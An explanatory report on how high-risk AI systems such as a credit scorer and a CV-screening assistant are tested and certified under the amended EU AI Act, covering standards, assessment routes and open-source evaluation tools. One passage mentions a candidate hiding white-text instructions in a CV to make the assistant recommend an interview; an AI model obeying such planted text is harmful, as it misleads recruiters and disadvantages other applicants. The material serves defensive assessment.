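# Open-source verification tools and public benchmarks in the certification of high-risk AI systems

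## What it means to certify an AI system, and where test tools come in

Certification of an AI system is a formal statement by an independent body that the system meets stated requirements. It is part of assurance, the wider work of giving others justified confidence in a system. Makers of lifts and medical devices have dealt with certifiers for decades, but many AI companies are still learning the vocabulary because of the EU AI Act. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems used for credit scoring, recruitment and safety components.

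Much of the evidence about high-risk AI systems can now come from free software and public data. A toolkit is released software that runs tests on a model or system and reports the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a stated property for every input in a stated region. None of them issues certificates. People have to take several steps to get from a tool's output to a certificate, and most of the difficulty in certifying AI is in those steps.

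Two invented systems illustrate this. One is a credit scorer. A bank feeds a small neural network about twenty numbers on each applicant (income, existing debt, missed payments and so on), the network estimates the chance that the applicant will repay, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. The other is a screening assistant. Recruiters give it a job description and CVs, and it summarises each candidate and recommends whether to interview them. Its provider rents the underlying language model from a large AI company instead of training one, and adds instructions, a document reader and an interface.

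Both systems are high-risk under the Act, but they need very different tests. The credit scorer returns one number, and the lender eventually learns whether the people who got loans repaid them. The assistant writes prose and may give a different recommendation when a recruiter runs the same CV twice. Nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done in the job.

### Testing, proving and validating

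Testing a system means trying it on particular cases. The international standard *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For the credit scorer, a tester might run 10,000 old applications through the network and count the mistakes. The count covers only those 10,000 applications. Any conclusion about new applications is a statistical inference, and its reliability depends on how closely the old applications resemble the new ones.

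The UK technology department's (DSIT's) *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes formal verification as using mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement. For example, the bank may want to be sure that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. If f(x) is the score of an applicant with data x, the property is that f(x′) ≥ f(x) for every pair x and x′ in a region R that differ only in income, with x′ having the higher income. A tester can try a million such pairs and report that none violated the property. Trying every pair is impractical, because twenty inputs with only ten possible values each give 10²⁰ applicants, and at a billion checks a second the run would take about three thousand years. A formal verifier instead analyses the network's arithmetic and can prove the property for all of R at once, though it may also find a counterexample or run out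 of time.

Verification requires someone to write the property as a formula over inputs and outputs. This is easy for "higher income never hurts" but hard for "recommends suitable candidates", so the screening assistant mostly has to be tested.

A test or a proof can also succeed against a requirement that was wrong to begin with, and validation checks for this. The October 2025 draft of the European quality-management standard for AI providers, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines validation as verification where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended purpose. In the draft's example, a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water needs its own validation before anyone uses it on human serum. Similarly, requirements for a credit scorer that suit salaried borrowers may be wrong for the self-employed, whose income in any one month gives a bank little information.

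"Validation" and "verification" each have a second meaning, which causes confusion. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" for the examples on which they tune a model during development, and the drafters at CEN added a note distinguishing this from their own use of "validation". In the standards, "verification" covers much more than proof. ISO/IEC uses it for confirming a claim with objective evidence, which may well be an ordinary test report. An engineer who calls a network "verified" may mean that one of its properties has been mathematically proved, while an auditor may think that somebody checked the records.

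### From a requirement to a decision

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements of a law or standard. ISO/IEC notes that it can also show that requirements are not met. Its standard divides the work into functions: selecting what to examine, determining its characteristics, reviewing whether that work was suitable and adequate, deciding whether it demonstrates conformity, and issuing a statement. For a particular system, these functions form a chain from requirement to measurable quantity, test, result, claim and decision.

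The credit scorer, for example, must not put women at a disadvantage. To test this, the bank has to choose a measure of disadvantage, such as the difference between the approval rates of men and women. It uses the records of 10,000 past borrowers, half of them women, whose repayment history it knows. The network approves 3,100 of the 5,000 men (62%) and 2,750 of the 5,000 women (55%), a gap of 7 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way. The bank has set the threshold for an acceptable gap at 10 points, and it claims that approval rates for men and women will differ by less than that in normal use. Somebody then decides whether the claim holds and whether it is enough.

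Nearly every step in that chain could have been different. Suppose 4,000 of the men and 3,500 of the women repaid, and the network approves 2,960 and 2,590 of them, which is 74% of each group. The gap among people who repay, which specialists call equal opportunity, is then zero. The same model on the same data shows a gap of 7 points or none, depending on the measure, and a toolkit can compute both instantly. Which measure captures "disadvantage" is a moral and legal question, because it depends on whether the bank may treat the difference in repayment between the two groups as a plain fact about risk, or whether that difference is itself a product of past disadvantage.

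There is also a gap between the result and the claim, because the test records contain only people to whom the bank once lent money, while the claim covers everyone who will apply. More computation on the same records will not close this gap.

The bank made up the 10-point figure, and it may have little choice but to do so. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expects requirements on how a provider chooses and justifies its metrics instead. If so, a provider will have to justify the threshold it sets.

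For the screening assistant, the chain weakens earlier. One measurable stand-in for "judges candidates on their qualifications" is how often the recommendation flips when only the name on the CV changes. Suppose it flips for 18 of 500 CVs. To interpret that figure, the tester also needs to run each CV twice with nothing changed. If 15 recommendations flip anyway, the names explain very little of the flipping. Even if changing the names had no effect, the assistant might still mark people down for a career break.

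The parties that sell or give away help with all this supply different links:

| Supplier | What it contributes | What someone else must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | Ready-made procedures, and the computation that turns outputs into a result | The measure, the data and the threshold |
| Formal verifier | A proof or a counterexample for one stated property | Whether the property matters and whether real inputs fall in the region |
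| Benchmark | Test items and a scoring rule, so a quantity and a test in one | Whether the items resemble the intended use, and usually the pass mark |
| Testing service | People who choose or adapt tests, run them and report | Whether the result is good enough |
| Certifier | Review of the evidence, the decision and the certificate | The requirement itself, which comes from a law, a standard or a scheme |

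Some of the evidence for certification doesn't come from software. CEN's draft lists ways to verify that controls on risks to fundamental rights work, including consultation with potentially affected people and review by independent experts from several fields. For example, rejected job applicants may know things about a screening assistant that aren't in any test set.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the same subject by who is responsible for each part. Governments write laws, standards organisations write standards and assessment procedures, academia and industry build tools and metrics, and developers and auditors carry out certification. When Agarwal and Nene applied the framework to fairness, they found many tools but very little certification. Developers test their own systems but generally issue no formal statement based on the results, and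 there are few recognised external schemes. The division of responsibility probably explains part of this gap. The well-known fairness toolkits predate the AI Act, so their developers did not design them around its requirements.

Those toolkits began as research libraries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which dates from 2018, collects more than eighty methods for attacking a model with manipulated inputs or defending it, and IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn, Google's What-If and Aequitas did similar work for bias. Governments later released their own tools. Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022, and the UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect in April 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code. Inspect consists of datasets of prompts with target answers, solvers that run the prompts through a model, and scorers that grade the output. Interoperable Europe's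 *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) presented it as the first open-source AI evaluation tool and the first backed by a government, which seems inconsistent with the earlier releases. India is funding its own fairness tool, Nishpaksh. Agarwal and Nene suggest that public money is needed because, with so many free tools available, building another may not be commercially viable.

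### Certifying a product, a management system or a laboratory

ISO/IEC distinguishes declaration from certification by who attests that a system conforms. A provider makes a declaration about its own system, while certification requires a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. A provider that hires a consultant is still making a declaration, because work an outsider does on its behalf and under its control counts as its own. The AI Act allows for both routes, depending on the system.

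A product certificate covers a particular system within a stated scope. Bodies that issue these certificates follow ISO/IEC 17065, which the European standards organisations' *Artificial Intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024) identifies as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI. Such certificates are still uncommon for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying the people who assess AI, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms, but left the certification of AI products out of scope.

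A management-system certificate covers an organisation. *Frequently Asked Questions* (CASCO, 2021), from ISO's committee on conformity assessment, describes a management system as the interacting elements an organisation uses to set policies, objectives and the processes to achieve them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. The rules for its certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), cover organisations that provide, develop or only use AI systems, so a bank that buys every model it runs could hold the certificate.

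Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a named kind of work. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. In September 2025, the UK government reported that UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001.

These are easy to confuse in a sales brochure. The screening assistant's provider might advertise that it is "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" and that "an accredited laboratory" tested its product. Both statements can be true even if the assistant discriminates. The auditor examined how the company manages AI, and a company can identify, record and discuss a risk, then accept it. The laboratory may have tested the assistant competently and reported a bad result, or its accreditation may be for another kind of test. A certificate for this year's version of the assistant is also poor evidence that the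 company would notice if next year's version got worse.

The JRC researchers also judged that ISO/IEC 42001 does not align with the AI Act in objectives or approach. They wrote that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is about harm to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a lender could meet its own objective of limiting bad loans and still do nothing for the people it wrongly turns away.

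Process evidence still has value, and medical-device regulation offers the best argument for it. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so under the older EU directives the bodies assessing devices that contained software expected to examine the manufacturer's whole quality system as well as the device. CEN-CENELEC reports that the current regulations no longer make this examination mandatory for software, but that it knows of no software manufacturer that has opted out of it. A well-run development process gives some reason to think that the provider looked for cases the tests don't cover.

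The AI Act draws on the same idea, and Europe now has a management standard written for the purpose. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the official citation of EN 18286, the finished version of CEN's draft. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act's requirements, while the older general standard, ISO 9001, also includes customers' expectations. EN 18286 applies to the provider's organisation. For accuracy, robustness and the other requirements on the system itself, the provider has to select further standards or technical solutions and show that they suffice.

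## Working out what the rules require you to show

A provider has to read the current version of the AI Act before it chooses any tests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the Act's definitions, one of its assessment routes and the dates on which the high-risk requirements start to apply. Accounts of its adoption date differ because Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, gives 8 July, when the two institutions signed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. For everyday use, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is handier than either text alone because it prints the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red.

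### Is the system high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight points, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The credit scorer falls under point 5, which covers evaluating people's creditworthiness. The screening assistant falls under point 4, which covers filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

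Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that a system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment without materially influencing the decision. The assistant almost certainly doesn't qualify, even though a recruiter makes the final choice, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and judging candidates from their CVs is profiling. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

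AI also counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws (on lifts, toys or medical devices, for example), or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only serves convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery no longer falls under this route. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

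Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, object that this test relies on each sector's view of risk, and that most of the sectoral laws were written before lawmakers considered AI. Their clearest example is custom-made medical devices. Most of these need no third-party assessment, even in the higher risk classes, so the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to the AI inside them. The amendment kept the third-party condition, so this gap remains.

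### Which articles call for test results

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and they vary a good deal in how much testing they call for.

| Article | Subject | Evidence that a provider has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Tests before release, against metrics and thresholds set beforehand |
| 10 | Data | Checks that data sets are representative enough, and an examination for bias |
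| 11 | Technical documentation | No tests of its own; the results go here |
| 12 | Logging | A demonstration that the system records events automatically |
| 13 | Instructions for use | Tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect |
| 14 | Human oversight | Evidence that people can understand, overrule and stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Measurements of all three, and the declared accuracy metrics |

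The testing requirement in Article 9 is easy to overlook because the title mentions only risk management. The article requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The bank therefore has to set its 10-point limit on the gap in approval rates before it runs the test. If it had chosen the limit after seeing the 7-point result, the limit would not count as "prior defined."

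Article 14 calls for testing human oversight, which no toolkit can do by itself. The screening assistant's provider might give recruiters a batch of CVs that includes some deliberately bad recommendations and count how many they catch. If recruiters nearly always go along with the assistant, their presence is weak evidence of oversight.

To check under Article 10 whether the credit scorer disadvantages an ethnic minority, the bank needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, but data-protection law restricts the use of such data. The amendment moved the permission to use it into a new Article 4a and extended that permission to other systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. The bank may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate for the purpose, and it must delete the records once it has corrected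 the bias. No other party may have access to the records, so the bank can't simply send them to an outside testing firm.

The assistant's provider also depends on the company whose language model it rents. Under Article 25, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and since the amendment, a breach can lead to a fine. People who publish free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt, so a provider that builds on one of these tools can't use the article to demand help from the volunteers who maintain it.

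### Article 15 has no pass mark

The first paragraph of *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The article sets no numerical thresholds. Setting them would be hard because the same requirement covers credit scorers, exam markers and medical device components, and the acceptable error rate differs widely among them.

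To show that a level is "appropriate", a provider has to relate it to the intended purpose and to the risks it identified under Article 9, so "as good as our competitors" is a weak argument by itself. The level also has to be maintained throughout the system's lifecycle, so results from before release do not remain sufficient. If the credit scorer was trained on data from borrowers in a boom, the bank needs to know how accurate it is in a recession.

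The provider must declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. A declaration can be true and still be of little use to a buyer. In the bank's test on 10,000 past borrowers, 7,500 had repaid. The network approved 5,550 of them, along with 300 of the 2,500 who had not. It was therefore right about 77.5% of the borrowers, only slightly better than the 75% it would have scored by approving everybody. It also turned away 88% of the borrowers who had not repaid, and 95% of the people it approved had repaid. The bank could truthfully declare any of these figures, but a rejected applicant would be more interested in the 26% of repaying borrowers the network refused.

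For robustness, the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This sounds stricter than "appropriate", but the Act doesn't explain how the two standards fit together. For the credit scorer, the relevant faults might be missing fields, or an annual income typed into a monthly box. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also deal with feedback loops. For example, a bank that retrains its network only on the people it approved never finds out which of its refusals were mistakes.

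The cybersecurity paragraph covers deliberate interference and names several attacks:

- poisoning the training data, or poisoning a ready-made component used in training
- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality

A candidate who uses hidden white text in a CV to tell the assistant to recommend an interview is attempting something close to the second of these.

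*Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The questions cover whether the provider has documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. The checklist is the institute's own reading of the article and has no legal force. A provider can also answer yes to "have you tested robustness?" even if the test went badly.

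### What a benchmark counts for in law

The second paragraph of Article 15 directs the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) and benchmarking authorities. This duty falls only on the Commission. Providers don't have to run any particular benchmark, and a good score on one doesn't give a system any legal status.

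The recital behind this paragraph, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, compares the task to EU law on measuring instruments. The law sets a maximum permissible error for water meters, and the industry has agreed ways of measuring it, but credit scorers have neither. The recital also provides for the Commission to work with international partners, but it sets no deadline and names no benchmark that the Commission has to deliver.

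European work on measuring accuracy and robustness also goes through a separate channel, the Commission's request for standards under Article 40, which could give a benchmark legal weight. If a harmonised standard on accuracy prescribed a particular test set and scoring rule, and the Commission cited that standard in the Official Journal, a provider that followed it would get the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers. Running the same benchmark from a public website, without following the standard, would not give the provider that presumption.

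Until that happens, a benchmark score is one piece of evidence, and the provider has to argue that it is relevant. Article 42 of the Act hints at what makes test data relevant. A system is presumed to meet the corresponding data requirement if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the specific setting of its intended use. This favours the bank's own loan records over even a well-known public credit data set from another country.

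### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines who checks all this. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, the provider checks its own system through a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the system's development and its monitoring after release match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. So neither the bank nor the assistant's provider needs a certifier, although both may hire one.

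This seems lenient for systems that can deprive people of a loan or a job. Lawmakers reasoned in the Act's recitals that professional certifiers had experience in product safety and that these systems pose different risks, so outside assessment should be limited at first. Someone who assesses lifts, for example, has no obvious expertise in discrimination. Article 43(6), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, empowers the Commission to move these systems to assessment by a notified body. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Jacobs and colleagues see a weakness in internal control because it involves a single assessment of the quality system, whereas a notified body has to keep that system under surveillance.

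Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of Annex III, are the exception. According to *Article 43* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, their providers can choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are lacking). If these don't exist, or have been applied only in part, the provider must use a notified body, which audits the quality system, examines the documentation, and can demand more tests or run its own. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

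AI in regulated products is assessed under the procedure in the relevant product law. Some of those procedures don't include an examination of the manufacturer's organisation. In an article published on 17 July 2026, Jacobs and colleagues argued that inspecting the product once is inconclusive if the AI keeps learning or if nobody can trace how it reaches its outputs. The Commission's first proposal for the amendment added an audit of the quality system but deleted the provisions on examining the AI's documentation and testing it. For some products, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without looking at the AI. The final text, published in the Official Journal a week after the article, requires both the audit and the checks on the AI.

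Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards in full. The amendment confirms that manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI keep this option, but only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until such standards or specifications exist, these manufacturers and makers of biometric systems must use notified bodies, which are in short supply. For now, existing notified bodies for these products may also assess the AI if they meet certain conditions and apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

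A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, whichever route applies. For the bank, that may happen every few years. The assistant's provider has to determine whether a change counts as substantial each time the company behind its language model releases a new version.

### The standards so far

Under the presumption of conformity, if a system follows a standard cited in the Official Journal, the burden shifts to public authorities to prove that the system does not comply, according to the European Commission. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and each cited standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act.

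The Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards are late. A timeline from the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the first deadline, which the Commission later moved to August 2026, the month when the high-risk requirements were originally due to apply.

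EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the approval process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standards organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) recommends it as a framework for governing AI and demonstrating conformity.

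The Commission's request to the standards organisations ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, but Article 17 covers quality management. The 2026 amendment refers more broadly to a presumption for the "requirements or obligations" of both parts of the Act, which supports the natural assumption that EN 18286 confers one for Article 17. Either way, the standard confers none for accuracy or robustness.

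When the Commission announced the citation in October, the other nine subjects, including robustness, conformity assessment and the data requirements that cover bias, had no cited standard. Cybersecurity and logging at least had drafts that anyone can buy. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) is a Slovenian edition of the cybersecurity draft, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is an edition of the logging draft. Both are dated 1 July 2026. ("prEN" marks a European standard that is still a draft.) Accuracy was further behind, as the part that covers it, prEN 18229-4, became a separate project only in August 2026.

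EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation. If the cybersecurity and logging standards take as long, the Commission will cite them around the middle of 2027. For an accuracy standard to be ready by December 2027, its draft would have to go out for comment around the end of 2026. These estimates are rough because they rest on one example, and a standard on measuring accuracy may well be more contentious than one on management procedures.

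The Act leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open and the standards will help to define it, so it matters a great deal who writes them. The drafting committee consists of experts from industry, academia and civil society, who join through national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group concerned about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process, complained to the European Ombudsman about the European Commission. The complaint led to an inquiry, to which the Commission replied. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop these standards.

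### What a provider can use in the meantime

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can still comply when none are available. Without them, the provider has to make the whole case for compliance itself, and an authority that disagrees has no presumption of conformity to overcome.

The drafts are a good place to start because they show what the committees currently consider good practice. A provider that builds its tests around a draft will probably have less to redo later, but drafts change, and the accuracy work has already been restructured once.

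International standards can fill some of the gaps. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of classifiers such as the credit scorer, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. They give a tester established procedures and definitions that an assessor will recognise, but following them creates no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, but it would create that presumption only once it was cited in the Official Journal. The Commission has ruled out this route for ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard fits the Act poorly.

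Another way to show compliance on cybersecurity is through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under both laws and meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The amendment has written this link between the two laws into the AI Act itself. Meeting those conditions does not show that the credit scorer is accurate.

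The bank should probably write down its metric and threshold, and its reasons for choosing them, before testing. It should probably also note which draft or international standard it followed and where it departed from it. If the final standard differs, the bank can then see which tests it has to repeat.

### Two readings of the delay

The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

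Standards, common specifications, guidance and the national authorities were all late, and lawmakers argued in the recitals to the amendment that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably. This is convincing for makers of biometric systems, who in August 2026 would have had no standards to apply for accuracy or robustness and would have had to find a notified body under a system that member states were still setting up. It is less convincing for the bank, which assesses itself and doesn't need a standard to do so. Without one, though, every lender would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" means and then wait to see whether a regulator agreed.

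A less charitable reading is that the EU gained time without fixing the problem. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Under the amendment, the Commission must have supporting measures in place in due time, but the standards organisations missed their first deadline, and missed the second for accuracy, cybersecurity and logging. More time also won't resolve all of the difficulty. If the JRC's doubts about prescribed thresholds prove right, the bank will have to choose its own accuracy threshold even after the standard is finished.

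The delay could also let some systems avoid the requirements indefinitely. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers may keep selling new copies of an exempt system. A private bank that puts its credit scorer into service in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design may never have to meet Article 15. The exemption would help the screening assistant's provider less, because a new language model could well count as a significant design change.

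## Choosing among the open-source tools

Tools with similar descriptions can do very different jobs, so a provider that knows what it has to show should choose tools by what each one can show. For a classifier like the credit scorer, that is usually how often the model is wrong and for whom, which statistical toolkits can measure. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn compare the model's results for different groups of people. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers four threats, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*: manipulated inputs, poisoned training data, theft of a model through repeated queries, and attacks on the privacy of the training data. AI Verify tests fairness, explainability and robustness, and includes checklists about how the organisation works.

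Systems built on language models need a harness, software that sends prompts to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. Inspect, Moonshot, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM mostly run sets of test items, while garak and Promptfoo specialise in attacks. Formal verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou provide proofs. Legal checkers such as EuConform and TERE4AI help users find out which parts of the AI Act apply to them, and most of these checkers never run the system.

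| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | Access it needs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Apache 2.0 | Saved model file and test data | Version 2.0 |
| ART | Linux Foundation project, begun at IBM | MIT | Weights for some attacks, outputs for others | No new release between July 2025 and June 2026 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Linux Foundation project, begun at IBM | Apache 2.0 | Predictions, outcomes and group labels | Available as a Python package |
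| Fairlearn | Community project, begun at Microsoft | MIT | Predictions, outcomes and group labels | Available as a Python package |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | An interface to the model or application | Beta, with frequent releases |
| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation | Apache 2.0 | An interface to the model or application | Version 0.7.6 in May, with few downloads |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI, a research non-profit | MIT | For many tests, the model's word probabilities | Public code in August |
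| HELM | Stanford University | Apache 2.0 | An interface or weights | Public code in August |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | An interface or weights | Public code in August |
| Promptfoo | Its founders' company | MIT | An interface to the model or application | OpenAI agreed to buy it in March |
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou | University teams | BSD | All of the network's weights | Research software |
| EuConform | An independent developer | MIT and EUPL 1.2 | Source code, and a local model for its bias test | Public code in May |
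| TERE4AI | University researchers | Open source | The system's documentation | Research tool, tried on two systems |

### What to check before adopting a tool

A tool has to measure what the provider's written requirement specifies. The bank set a limit on the gap in approval rates between men and women. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists eight fairness metrics, all of which depend on whether the applicants repaid. If the bank used only these metrics, it would never calculate the approval-rate gap. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 both calculate it directly.

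The access a tool needs can rule it out, whatever its features. AI Verify loads a saved copy of the model, and a formal verifier needs every weight in the network. The bank has both the saved copy and the weights. The screening assistant's provider can reach its rented model only through an interface, so it needs a tool like Moonshot. According to AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, Moonshot works with an access key or a short custom connector. Some language-model tests also need the probability that the model assigned to each word, which not every AI company supplies.

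Somebody may reopen the conformity file years later and want to repeat a test, so the provider has to be able to pin the version it used. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten releases of Inspect between 3 and 26 September alone. Frequent releases are a good sign of maintenance, and a provider can keep using an old one, but it has to record which one it used. It also has to record the version of the ready-made tests, which come in a separate package with its own version numbers. A rented model is harder to pin, since the company that runs it can withdraw the version the provider tested.

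Raw results are useful only if people can find what they need in them. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe a review at the bank BNP Paribas in which someone asked which tests lay behind a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. To answer, staff had to search a 209-line log for the ten responses that had produced the score. The team compared several established tools, including HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and garak, as they stood in August 2026, and found that none produced documentation tied to a particular run. The team's own open-source dashboard, VERA, produces it. In a small trial, ten people took an average of 30 seconds to answer a question with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. Everyone used the two in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference.

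ART remains popular, with almost 28,000 downloads in thirty days according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, but its latest version in June 2026 was still 1.20.1, from July 2025. That version has a security flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, one ART component loads model files without a setting that blocks hidden code, so anyone who can plant a malicious file in the right place can run their own program on the tester's machine. The component belongs to ART's integration with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs, so a bank that doesn't use the integration avoids this route of attack. Testing laboratories face more risk because they routinely load other people's models.

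Moonshot has the opposite problem. Although Ecosyste.ms' *Moonshot* shows that its developers were still changing the code in February 2026, depscope's *aiverify-moonshot* put its downloads at about 19 a week that May. Some users may install it in other ways, but with so few downloads, there are probably few people to notice a scoring bug. Old dependencies can also cause problems. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* specifies scikit-learn 1.2.2, a 2023 version of a common machine-learning library, so a model saved with a newer version may not load.

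None of these checks establishes that a tool's results are correct, which takes separate evidence called tool qualification.

### Who owns the test software

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, subject to closing conditions, and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents. This is a big loss to the independent field. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 used it each month. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project, and The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported a pledge to keep its current licence.

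The sale matters most to providers who rent their model from OpenAI. If the screening assistant runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI will own both the model and the software that tests it for weaknesses. Anyone can read the code, so a test rigged in OpenAI's favour would be risky for the company and fairly easy to expose. It would be much harder to notice that an attack is missing from the tool. OpenAI also decides which features go into the free version and which go only into Frontier.

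An open licence lets users copy the last version they trust and develop it themselves, but few small providers have the staff for that. It is cheaper to run a second attack tool with a different owner and compare the results. Both example systems go through internal control, an assessment procedure with no rule on who owns the test software, so ownership affects only how much weight the evidence deserves.

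Some projects try to avoid the problem by placing the software with a foundation. Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval* describes an evaluation platform, launched in 2026, that no single organisation controls. Its developers started from FlagEval, a framework by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and now maintain a separate European codebase. Foundation ownership protects a tool from a change of owner but doesn't fund its maintenance. ART also belongs to a foundation, and its users waited at least eleven months for a new release. An AI company may well maintain a tool better than a foundation would, even if it is a worse owner.

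### When a legal questionnaire looks like a test

Many providers will begin with a compliance checker, usually an online form that they fill in about a system to get a report on its status under the AI Act. One checker, run by a non-profit organisation, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. In September 2026, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues published the first systematic study of such tools, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They found 45 checkers and selected 12 using criteria such as public access and popularity. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as benchmark results or model documentation.

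The researchers wrote six test cases, including a CV-screening system much like the assistant, an online shop's chatbot and a spam filter. They put all six through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. Separately, they recorded which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 checkers covered.

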